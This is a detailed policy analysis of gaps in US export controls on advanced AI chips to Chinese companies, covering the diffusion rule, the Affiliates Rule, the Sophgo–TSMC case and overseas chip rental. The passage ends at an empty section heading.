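The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, but it didn't explain what would happen to the older requirement that BIS had moved into that rule.

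| Period | Licence requirement for .a chips | Licence requirement for .b chips |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 to January 2025 | § 744.23, headquarters test | § 744.23, headquarters test |
| January to 13 May 2025 | § 742.6, worldwide requirement | § 744.23, headquarters test |
| 13 May 2025 to 31 May 2026 | § 742.6, in doubt | § 744.23, headquarters test |
| From 31 May 2026 | § 742.6, confirmed for Chinese-owned buyers | § 744.23, headquarters test |

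The doubt probably didn't begin before 13 May. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with the diffusion rule's changes, and a grace period for a stricter rule is unlikely to have released them from the existing rule.

Taken literally, the announcement meant that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for a chip in paragraph .b but not for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are many times more powerful. BIS can hardly have intended that, and a careful exporter should have suspected as much. But the only licence requirement for the Blackwell chip was in a rule that BIS had told its officials not to enforce.

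### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS answered the question in guidance published on a Sunday, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) called "a rare weekend release" in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Two days earlier, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author alleged that nothing now restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips.

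The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer itself is somewhere else.

In the next paragraph, BIS dates the requirement to 17 November 2023, describes its move to § 742.6, and says it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule's "new compliance requirements". If "new" limited the suspension to requirements the rule introduced, BIS never suspended the headquarters test, which was more than a year older than the rule. Hogan Lovells and Rosenbaum and Levitt both describe the 2025 announcement more broadly, as a decision not to enforce the rule.

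BIS says it had "recently" received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for .a chips, and confirms that it was. It reasons that because the requirement predates the diffusion rule, the promise not to enforce applies only to buyers without a Chinese headquarters or parent.

BIS then allows data centres to keep using the chips they have, and ends by referring exporters to its procedures for applying for licences and voluntarily disclosing their own violations. The reference to disclosure suggests BIS thought some sellers might have violations to report.

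BIS also made the requirement stricter than it was in 2023. It said the requirement continues under § 742.6, which, as Hogan Lovells points out, has no "knowledge" condition. A sale can therefore now be a breach even if the buyer deceived the seller about its parent company. Baker McKenzie argues instead that the May 2025 announcement had in effect returned exporters to the 2023 version. Under that version, BIS would have to show that anyone who sold chips to a disguised subsidiary during the year when the rule was unclear knew about the parent. The wording of the guidance supports Hogan Lovells's reading.

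The guidance came 383 days, or about twelve and a half months, after the announcement. Tech Times gives the same two dates but puts the gap at "nearly 18 months". It may have confused the gap with the almost 18 months from November 2023 to May 2025, when the test was undisputedly in force. The article also attributes a sentence by Rosenbaum and Levitt to BIS, which is a reason for some caution about its account of the memo. Still, such a memo would explain why BIS published the guidance on a Sunday.

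### Were the sales legal?

A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that trade lawyers mostly agreed it was a clarification. China's commerce ministry nevertheless accused the United States of abusing export controls.

Critics said the government had allowed the shipments. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), a report based on Reuters, described a "year-old potential loophole" that the Commerce Department had created. On 2 June, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced American chips reach Chinese companies through outdated rules. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, treated the guidance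 as an admission of failure in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026).

The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that some administration officials worried companies such as Alibaba could have bought Blackwell servers legally through foreign subsidiaries. According to Tech Times, Bloomberg described a week of internal argument over whether the administration's own policy had opened the gap.

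BIS has the better legal argument. On GAO's reading, the worldwide requirement was still law, so selling a Blackwell chip to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence would have broken the written rule even if the headquarters test had disappeared as a separate requirement.

In practice, though, a company deciding whether to ship cares about what BIS will punish, and for a year BIS had given companies reason to think it wouldn't punish them. Licensing records would largely show whether many companies acted on this. If exporters kept applying for licences to supply Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore after May 2025, they thought the test still applied; if applications stopped while sales to the region grew, they probably didn't. But the law requires BIS to keep most such records confidential, as BIS told a commenter who asked for more licensing data in 2023.

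It is also unclear why the question took a year to come up. Exporters who believed they could sell freely had little reason to ask BIS, since it would most likely have told them they needed a licence. BIS could have prevented the problem by adding a sentence to any of the three other guidance documents it issued on 13 May 2025.

### What the subsidiaries may have bought

The only public estimate of the number of chips exported is in the hundreds of thousands. It comes from an unnamed chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge", cited in another version of the Reuters story, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Asia Times repeated the figure as "industry estimates", which makes it sound as if it had more than one source. The Reuters story also quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who called the loophole "a HUGE problem".

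If the estimate is right and means 200,000 chips, each only as fast as an H100, their combined processing performance would be about 3.2 billion TPP, compared with about 2.4 billion for the million H20s that the Institute for Progress thought had reached China by April 2025. Blackwell chips are faster than the H100, so the true difference would be greater.

Some indirect evidence supports heavy buying. Asia Times reported that many Chinese companies rushed to install racks in Singapore and Malaysia after May 2025 and bought Nvidia chips in large quantities. FDD noted that orders to Southeast Asia had surged, but said the number sold to Chinese companies was unclear. American and local companies were also building data centres in the region, and some rented computing to Chinese customers, which was a separate gap in the controls. An industry source counting the chips Chinese companies used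 could easily have included rented ones.

### Chips already installed

BIS told "bona fide operators of data centers" that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of advanced chips. Without this statement, they might have had to switch the chips off, because General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids a company to deal in goods that it knows were exported in violation of the rules. Hogan Lovells reads the statement to mean that continued use would not count as a breach.

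The provision is consistent with BIS's claim that the requirement never lapsed, because operators would hardly have needed such protection if every sale had been legal. But it means a Chinese subsidiary that bought chips without a licence can keep training models with them. BIS did not define a bona fide operator, or say whether a Chinese subsidiary that owns its data centre qualifies.

FDD wants the department to start revoking access to the chips. That would be harder than stopping new sales, because the chips are in other countries and some may belong to operators who bought them in good faith and serve many customers besides Chinese ones. However, Washington could have pressed the companies that service the machines but chose not to. So the guidance may have ended the buying in May 2026 without reducing the computing power that Chinese companies already had abroad.

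### The Affiliates Rule

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 because the Entity List restricted only the companies it named. Under the rule, a company automatically faces the same restrictions as a listed one if listed companies together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. A company restricted this way also counts as a restricted owner of any company in which it holds a stake.

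For example, suppose that companies A and Z are on the Entity List and the others are not:

| Company | Owners | Restricted share | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A 60%, outsiders 40% | 60% | Yes |
| C | B 50%, outsiders 50% | 50% | Yes |
| D | C 30%, Z 20%, outsiders 50% | 50% | Yes |
| E | C 49%, outsiders 51% | 49% | No |

The exporter applies the test afresh at each level instead of multiplying the percentages along the chain, so D is covered. Multiplying would give A 60% of 50%, or 30%, of C, and C would not be covered. A's share of D would be only 9%, and even with Z's 20% the listed companies would own just 29% of it.

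This makes the rule broad, but like the TPP limits, it gives companies a threshold they can stay under. If A sells 11 percentage points of B to a friendly investor, its stake falls to 49% and the rule no longer covers B. C then has no restricted owner, and D's restricted share drops to the 20% that belongs to Z, so the rule no longer covers them either, though A may still control all three companies in practice.

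The Affiliates Rule adds little for chips in 3A090 when the affiliate's ultimate parent is Chinese, because the headquarters test already requires a licence. It adds more for ordinary goods that a listed company can't buy under its own name. CSIS describes roughly this problem in its account of how Huawei and SMIC obtained chipmaking tools through partner firms and shell companies, although the rule wouldn't work against a shell company that hid its owners well.

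### Suspended after six weeks

BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, BIS estimated that a year's suspension would reduce licence applications by 245. This small number is probably a poor measure of the trade affected, because an exporter who expects a refusal usually looks for another customer instead of applying.

BIS had set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, with instructions for removing each amended passage from the EAR and then putting it back on that date. BIS therefore had to act again to keep the gap open. Five days before the deadline, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce.

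In November 2025 BIS listed every passage it was suspending, so exporters knew exactly what had changed. It did not do this for the diffusion rule in May 2025. If it had, it would have had to decide what to do with the headquarters test, which might have prevented a year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries.

Because the rule was suspended, exporters have been able to sell to unlisted affiliates for all but about six weeks since September 2025, so it would be wrong to count the affiliate gap as closed since then. The suspended rule still matters, though, because it will apply again immediately if BIS lets the suspension expire. BIS has already done the drafting, so the remaining delay comes entirely from the decision to wait.

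The suspension also gave buyers a year's notice of what BIS would restrict and when, which they could use to stockpile or to reduce a stake to 49%. BIS argued in 2023 that delaying the October 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. A long suspension carries the same risk, and repeated extensions add to it, though buyers may feel less urgency if they expect another extension.

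The government may have made a good deal. The truce presumably brought concessions it valued more than the Affiliates Rule, and BIS can still add an important affiliate to the Entity List by name. But when the government uses a control in a negotiation, the date the gap closes depends partly on the other side.

### The open intervals

The subsidiary gap first opened on 21 October 2022, when the original chip controls took effect. The October 2023 rule is the earliest clear evidence that BIS knew of it, so the noticing time, measured to that rule, is an upper limit. The noticing time for the second opening is also an upper limit, measured to the memo of 29 May 2026, because BIS didn't date the questions it received from exporters.

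The affiliate gap is older than the chip controls, but the table counts it from the same day in October 2022 to allow comparison. The time taken to notice the gap is zero because BIS itself applied the list only to named companies.

| Part | Subsidiaries, first opening | Subsidiaries, second opening (disputed) | Affiliates of listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 21 October 2022 | 13 May 2025 | Counted from 21 October 2022 |
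| Noticing time | at most 361 days | at most 381 days | 0 days |
| Decision time | any remainder of the 361 days | at least 2 days | about 1,075 days |
| Effect time | 31 days | 0 days | about 0 days |
| Open interval | 392 days | 383 days | about 1,075 days, then 390 more by 5 December 2026 |

BIS says the headquarters test never lapsed. If so, the rules left a gap only for the first 392 days, and the second opening was a failure of enforcement. If the test did lapse, as critics say, Chinese subsidiaries could buy the best chips without a licence for 775 of the 1,318 days between October 2022 and the end of May 2026, or nearly three-fifths of the time.

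The affiliate gap was still open in early December 2026. If BIS lets the suspension end on 10 January 2027, the gap will have been open for about 1,500 days since October 2022, with one break of about six weeks.

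## Chips made at TSMC for Huawei, 2023 to 2026

Huawei lost access to TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan, in 2020. Yet in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made dies, probably millions of them, for Huawei's Ascend AI processors on orders from another Chinese company, Sophgo. BIS already required a licence for such sales. The gap was in checking what was being made, because TSMC relied largely on its customers to tell it what their chips could do.

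### What a foundry knows about its orders

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. The designer sends it a file describing the circuits, and the foundry prints them on wafers. A packaging company, or sometimes the foundry itself, then cuts out the dies and mounts them, sometimes beside high-bandwidth memory, to make a finished processor. If the customer uses a separate packaging company, the foundry may never see the finished processor.

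The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some chips made in Taiwan. A chip made abroad falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major part of that factory's equipment, is such a product. One version of the rule covers chips above the 3A090 limits, and another chips for certain companies on the Entity List. According to PhoneArena, the Commerce Department used such a rule in 2020 to stop foundries that use American technology from supplying Huawei with cutting-edge chips.

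In October 2023 BIS told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was a warning sign they had to investigate before shipping. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits, but foundries had no such guidance for those chips. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Even a suspicious foundry might learn little from the design file, because its contract could forbid it to analyse the file and performance is hard to work out from a design.

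### Sophgo's order and its discovery

Sophgo is a chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, according to TrendForce (2024). Reuters reported that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched one found in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Reuters couldn't establish how the chip got to Huawei. But two companies are very unlikely to design the same die independently, so the match is strong evidence that TSMC was making Huawei's design.

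TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, found the die when it took apart a 910B. It told TSMC, which told the Commerce Department in about the second week of October 2024. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC had also received a suspicious order for a chip resembling the processor, so it may already have had doubts. However, TSMC had been making the dies since 2023.

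TSMC probably had little reason to look for Huawei's design among its orders. SMIC was known to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei in China, so a new Ascend processor didn't by itself suggest that a foreign foundry had made it.

The government then acted quickly. On 18 October, *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’* (Lim, 2024) covered reports of an American investigation. Four days later, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) described the teardown. By the end of the month, TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo.

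The Commerce Department also sent TSMC a letter restricting shipments to China of chips for AI and graphics processors made with 7-nanometre or more advanced technology (The Korea Times, 2024). The order took effect on 11 November (The Star, *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China*, 2024), about a month after TSMC's warning.

The letter bound only TSMC, but Samsung also makes advanced chips for Chinese companies. BIS therefore published the foundry due diligence rule, which covers all foundries and packagers, on 16 January 2025. At the same time, it added 14 entities in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List.

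### How many dies Huawei obtained

The highest public estimates are close to three million dies. Cryptopolitan's *Huawei allegedly smuggled 2.9 million TSMC dies through an intermediary* (2025), which covers teardowns by TechInsights and the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 2.9 million. Particle News, a news aggregator, attributes nearly three million to unnamed analysts, which is probably the same estimate. A letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, refers only to "millions" and calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)).

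A teardown can show which factory made a die, but not how many like it were made. Analysts have to estimate the total from other data, such as wafer orders or the number of processors Huawei has sold, and neither outlet explains how the analysts did this. The estimate could easily be wrong by a large margin.

The figure of 2.9 million dies is at least physically plausible. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 dies as large as the A100's, so 2.9 million would take around 48,000 wafers. In late 2024, SMIC produced 7-nanometre wafers at a rate in the low tens of thousands a month. Huawei would have obtained the equivalent of a few months of SMIC's 7-nanometre output, or more if TSMC's wafers contained fewer defects.

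Huawei's later processor, the 910C, combines two dies, so 2.9 million dies could make up to 1.45 million processors. Particle News reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 in 2026. At that rate the dies would last more than two years, though Huawei had already used some in the 910B. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which could run out sooner.

Huawei was still using the dies long after TSMC had cut off Sophgo. TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of Huawei's 910C in August 2025 and found TSMC-made dies in its teardown.

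### The presumption

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packager must presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip under paragraph .a of 3A090, and so needs a licence, unless someone BIS trusts vouches for it. The rule covers logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything more advanced, and all logic chips with non-planar transistors.

| Who vouches for the chip | What is required |
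|---|---|
| An approved designer | BIS has vetted the company; the first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek |
| An authorised designer | The company is based in Taiwan or a close partner country, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit |
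| An approved packager | It packages the chip and gives the same attestation; the first list had 24 names |

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS chose this test because a foundry knows which process it used, and a packager knows which dies it put together. Neither has to measure the chip's performance. For each die they calculate:

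Approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

The density is the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 90 million, a package reaches 30 billion at about 333 mm² of silicon. Two dies of 200 mm² each would total 36 billion, so a designer can't avoid the limit by splitting a large chip and joining the pieces in one package. Leaving part of a die empty doesn't help either, because the formula counts the transistors that would fit there.

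Before this rule, a foundry could ship an advanced chip if the customer said it was uncontrolled and nothing looked wrong. If the customer was lying, somebody had to discover it, as an engineer did in Huawei's case by taking apart a finished product. Under the presumption, the foundry can't ship an advanced chip until a trusted company supplies evidence that it is uncontrolled or BIS grants a licence. BIS no longer has to detect each false order to stop it. The foundry has to check every order instead, and it has a strong reason to do so because it would break the rules by shipping without that evidence or a licence.

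Sophgo would have had much more trouble under this system. As a Chinese company, it could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so it would have needed an attestation from the foundry or an approved packager. Huawei's large die would probably have failed the transistor test.

A front company in Taiwan might have had a better chance of getting the chips. Until the end of 2026, a designer there can become authorised without applying to BIS, as long as it has no known Chinese parent and supplies the required information. The foundry has to check, for instance, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or someone seems to be overpaying. But it reports to BIS only once a quarter, so BIS might again have found out only after the chips had left. A chip shipped on 1 February 2025 might not have appeared in a report until 31 May.

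The rule also affects many non-AI products, such as phone processors, that are made with the same manufacturing technology as AI chips. CSIS warned that a foundry might have to withhold a harmless chip because no company on the lists could vouch for it. BIS expected only 375 extra licence applications a year.

### Doubt about the licence requirement

The presumption puts a chip into a category, but a separate provision has to require a licence for that category. BIS had relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the diffusion rule, which it released the same week as the presumption. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, foundries had reason to ask what effect the presumption still had.

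The problem mainly concerned designers outside China, because companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent clearly needed a licence under the May 2026 guidance. But a front company tries to look like an independent designer in another country. If no licence requirement applied to that designer, the foundry could send it unpackaged dies without checking whether they were controlled.

BIS had acted as though the foundry rule was still in force. In April 2026 it extended a deadline for chip designers from 13 April to 31 December, to give them more time to apply for approved status and itself more time to process the applications (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026)). The extension didn't settle whether BIS would penalise a foundry that shipped without a licence.

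Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, pointed out that the May guidance left this open as well, according to *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In the letter published on 10 August, Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. He suggested either guidance like that of 31 May or a new rule that formally removed the diffusion rule and imposed a separate worldwide licence requirement on foundries and packagers.

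Moolenaar acknowledged that many companies already seemed to assume they needed licences. Doubt about whether licences were required may therefore have let few chips through, especially at TSMC, which had good reason to be careful after Sophgo. The doubt would have mattered more if a foundry had shipped chips to a front company and then cited the May 2025 announcement in its defence.

### Fewer ways around the presumption

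BIS partly answered Moolenaar's request with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It kept the presumption but made it harder for some designers to overcome. According to a South Korean report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the change affects designers with a location or ultimate parent in China and other countries of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager. Unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, the foundry needs a licence.

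The concern was that a Chinese-funded company in Southeast Asia could split an AI chip into designs that were each below the transistor limit and have them made in Taiwan or South Korea.

A source told Reuters that several Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology before 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). This is surprising because the letter of November 2024 had restricted that kind of chip. The most likely explanation is that the designs stayed below the transistor limit, but Reuters couldn't verify how the chips were made.

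TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. Chinese designers would generally have to use 28- or 40-nanometre technology, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also began to scrutinise customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe and the United States.

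Samsung also paused some shipments. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report naming Baidu's chip business and ByteDance as Samsung customers, though how much Samsung held back isn't known. Phone chips are affected too, because Chinese designers can no longer avoid a licence by showing that a chip isn't for AI. One industry source expected Washington to approve most phone chips but thought the wait could seriously disrupt production.

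BIS did not adopt Moolenaar's proposal for a separate worldwide requirement. A foundry that presumed a front company's chip was controlled could therefore still deliver it in a country where no licence was required, unless the foundry knew that a Chinese company was behind the order.

### The open intervals

The Sophgo gap opened when TSMC made the first dies that Sophgo ordered. Moolenaar's letter gives only the year, 2023, so the table allows for any day of that year. The table puts TSMC's warning to the Commerce Department at 10 October 2024, which should be right to within a few days.

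The last column covers the disputed period after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. Its noticing time runs to 31 May 2026, when McGuire commented on the new guidance. This is an upper limit because foundries may have raised the question with BIS earlier.

| Part | Sophgo gap at TSMC | Same gap at all foundries | Doubt about the licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing time | about 284 to 648 days | about 284 to 648 days | at most 383 days |
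| Decision time | about 32 days | about 98 days | at least 169 days |
| Effect time | 0 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| Open interval | 316 to 680 days | 397 to 761 days | 555 days |

For TSMC, decision time ends on 11 November 2024, when the letter took effect, because the reports don't give the date it was sent. For the other foundries, effect time runs from the rule's publication to 31 January 2025, when they had to comply.

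In the TSMC case, at least 90% of the time it took to close the gap passed before the gap was noticed, or at least 70% if the interval runs until the rule applied to every foundry. The A800 was noticed within days because server makers offered it openly. Sophgo's order was harder to detect because it depended on TSMC not knowing whose chip it was making.

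## Renting chips in overseas data centres, 2009 to 2027

US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent AI chips overseas until 19 November 2026. A Chinese company could rent them in Malaysia under its own name, whereas Huawei got its dies from TSMC through another company's orders. From late 2023, the headquarters test kept a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary from buying an H100 without a licence, but a Malaysian company could still buy the chip, install it where the subsidiary would have, and rent it to the subsidiary.

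### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the EAR do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer who logs in to a distant computer sends it work and receives results, but the computer doesn't move.

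BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

These opinions mattered little at first, because most Chinese companies could buy the best data-centre chips. Only companies on the Entity List had much reason to rent chips abroad, because they couldn't import them. That changed on 21 October 2022, when the first chip controls took effect, so the count starts on that date. Starting in 2009 would add almost 14 years in which there was no general chip control.

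A company that trains a model abroad has to get its data there. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an essay on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for about 300 servers that the engineers' employer had rented. At the usual eight chips per server, those servers would hold around 2,400 chips, somewhat more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Chinese companies later trained models over the network, in data centres in South-East Asia and the Nordic countries.

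### Known but open

In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS said it was concerned that China could use cloud services to undermine the controls, and it asked the public how to respond.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The trade group i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal's definition of a cloud product had no coherent scope and that it gave too little guidance on adequate identity checks. It also said the department had ignored how much providers can find out about their customers.

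The department does not appear to have issued a final version. Even if it had, Chinese companies could have kept renting chips, because the proposal would have required providers to identify their customers, not refuse them. It also covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company with its own data centre.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have restricted renting indirectly, by limiting how many chips most countries could receive. When the Trump administration dropped it that May, BIS warned exporters about supplying data centres that would train AI for Chinese military or intelligence purposes. Ordinary commercial training remained legal. According to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East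 Asian data centres.

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, after passing an earlier version in September 2024. The bill would let the government control remote access to restricted items the same way it controls shipping them. It still wasn't law in mid-November 2026.

BIS eventually issued its rule under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, which was already in force when the gap opened, so the agency did not need to wait for a new law.

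Some of the wait may have been deliberate, because renting has advantages for the United States over selling. The chips stay out of China, and the operator can cut the customer off. But a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 takes up less than a terabyte, so a company can copy it to China as soon as training ends, and cutting off access afterwards does not undo that.

### How the November 2026 rule works

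BIS controlled the chips according to how their owner would use them, rather than declaring that renting is an export. Under the new § 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to investigate.

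BIS considers licence applications involving rented chips case by case. This is more lenient than its policy for many direct sales to Chinese companies, where its default is to refuse a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts this across "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. For example, if two linked sites in Johor, Malaysia, each supply 500 H100s to Chinese customers, each is below the limit at about 7.9 million, but together they reach 15.8 million and need a licence. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

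The requirement also applies if a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a large volume to Chinese ones. Its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. A server maker cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign machine, because the EAR's usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply here.

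Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because it has little direct power over a service that hasn't changed, since the chips have already arrived and nobody is exporting or transferring anything. But an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips has good reason to comply.

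BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption could become a new gap, because a cluster used to rank videos can also train a language model, and an exporter would find it hard to tell if this was happening.

The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States, because nobody exported those chips. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify these customers.

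### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives 758 chips, or about 95 servers. Each server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so the installation would need about one megawatt.

Newer chips reach the limit much sooner, partly because they are faster and partly because Nvidia has added very fast 4-bit arithmetic. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity for its Blackwell racks, and the training and inference speeds it announced for its Vera Rubin rack. Each rack holds 72 chips.

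| System | Trillion operations per second at 4 bits | TPP | Whole racks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 720,000 | 2.88 million | 4 |
| GB300 rack | 1,080,000 | 4.32 million | 2 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 2,520,000 (training) to 3,600,000 (inference) | 10.1 to 14.4 million | 1 or 0 |

A GB300 rack comes to 1,080,000 × 4 = 4,320,000. Two racks total 8.64 million, and three total 12.96 million. A data centre might need a licence to rent out just one of the newest racks.

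This is a tight limit for a commercial data centre, but DeepSeek could still have trained V3 within it, taking about 153 days on 758 H100s rather than 57 days on its 2,048 H800s. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power, without anyone needing a licence, to train a leading model of late 2024 in about five months. Training a leading model of 2026 would be much harder, unless the company could divide the work between sites that don't count as linked.

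### Why the rule came in November 2026

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

The rule can't have been only a response to the scandal, though Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that the administration might share a draft with industry as soon as September, and officials are unlikely to have written the 132-page published text in a week.

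The draft was also still changing. Reports on 11 November said the Commerce Department planned to add Norway and South Africa to the countries that need a licence for chips, and to focus on Blackwell and later chips. When BIS released the rule five days later, it had dropped both countries from the list, and the data-centre control covered all chips in 3A090.

Disagreement inside the government probably explains much of the final delay. According to 황, Axios reported that President Trump had ordered tougher enforcement against illegal chip flows to China and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had delayed it. That account would fit BIS's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

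The administration also had to consider Congress, where Democrats had just won both houses. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip smuggling. Most likely, a rule on renting was already well advanced, and the scandal made it too risky for anyone in the government to hold it back.

Megaspeed is an odd reason for a rule on renting. If the suspicions are right, chips went to China, which was already illegal. The same rule's licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries addresses that more directly than its data-centre control does.

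### Data centres already in use

BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". The existing controls it refers to are chiefly the headquarters test, which covered sales of chips but not rentals.

Morrison Foerster writes that, in the rule, BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If the chips in those data centres had needed a licence all along, servicing or even running them could violate General Prohibition Ten.

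BIS told the industry in opinions of 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, and it had not withdrawn that advice. This gives operators a strong answer, but the opinions covered only the service. They did not excuse a seller who used a rental contract as cover for supplying chips to a Chinese-owned company, and some arrangements may have been close to that. For example, an operator might buy chips to one Chinese customer's specification, give that customer the whole building and let its engineers run the machines. A lawyer could argue that the customer was the real end user, in which case the headquarters test would apply.

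### How much Chinese companies rented

Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese companies can remotely use computing power equivalent to about a million H100s, roughly 75% of it in South-East Asia. The total is about 1,300 times what a data centre can now supply without a licence. It may include chips that Chinese subsidiaries own as well as rented ones.

Power supply provides a rough check on the estimate. If the South-East Asian part were all H100s, the 750,000 chips would draw about 950 megawatts. Data centres in Johor, the region's busiest site, had a load of about 900 megawatts in 2025, up from 10 in 2021, and they also served many customers who weren't Chinese. The estimate is therefore too high for Johor alone if the chips were H100s. It is more plausible if many were Blackwell chips, which do the same work with less than half the power, and if a good share were elsewhere in the region.

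Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, also finds that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's rental market. Losing these customers would hurt operators that built data centres for them.

### The first weeks

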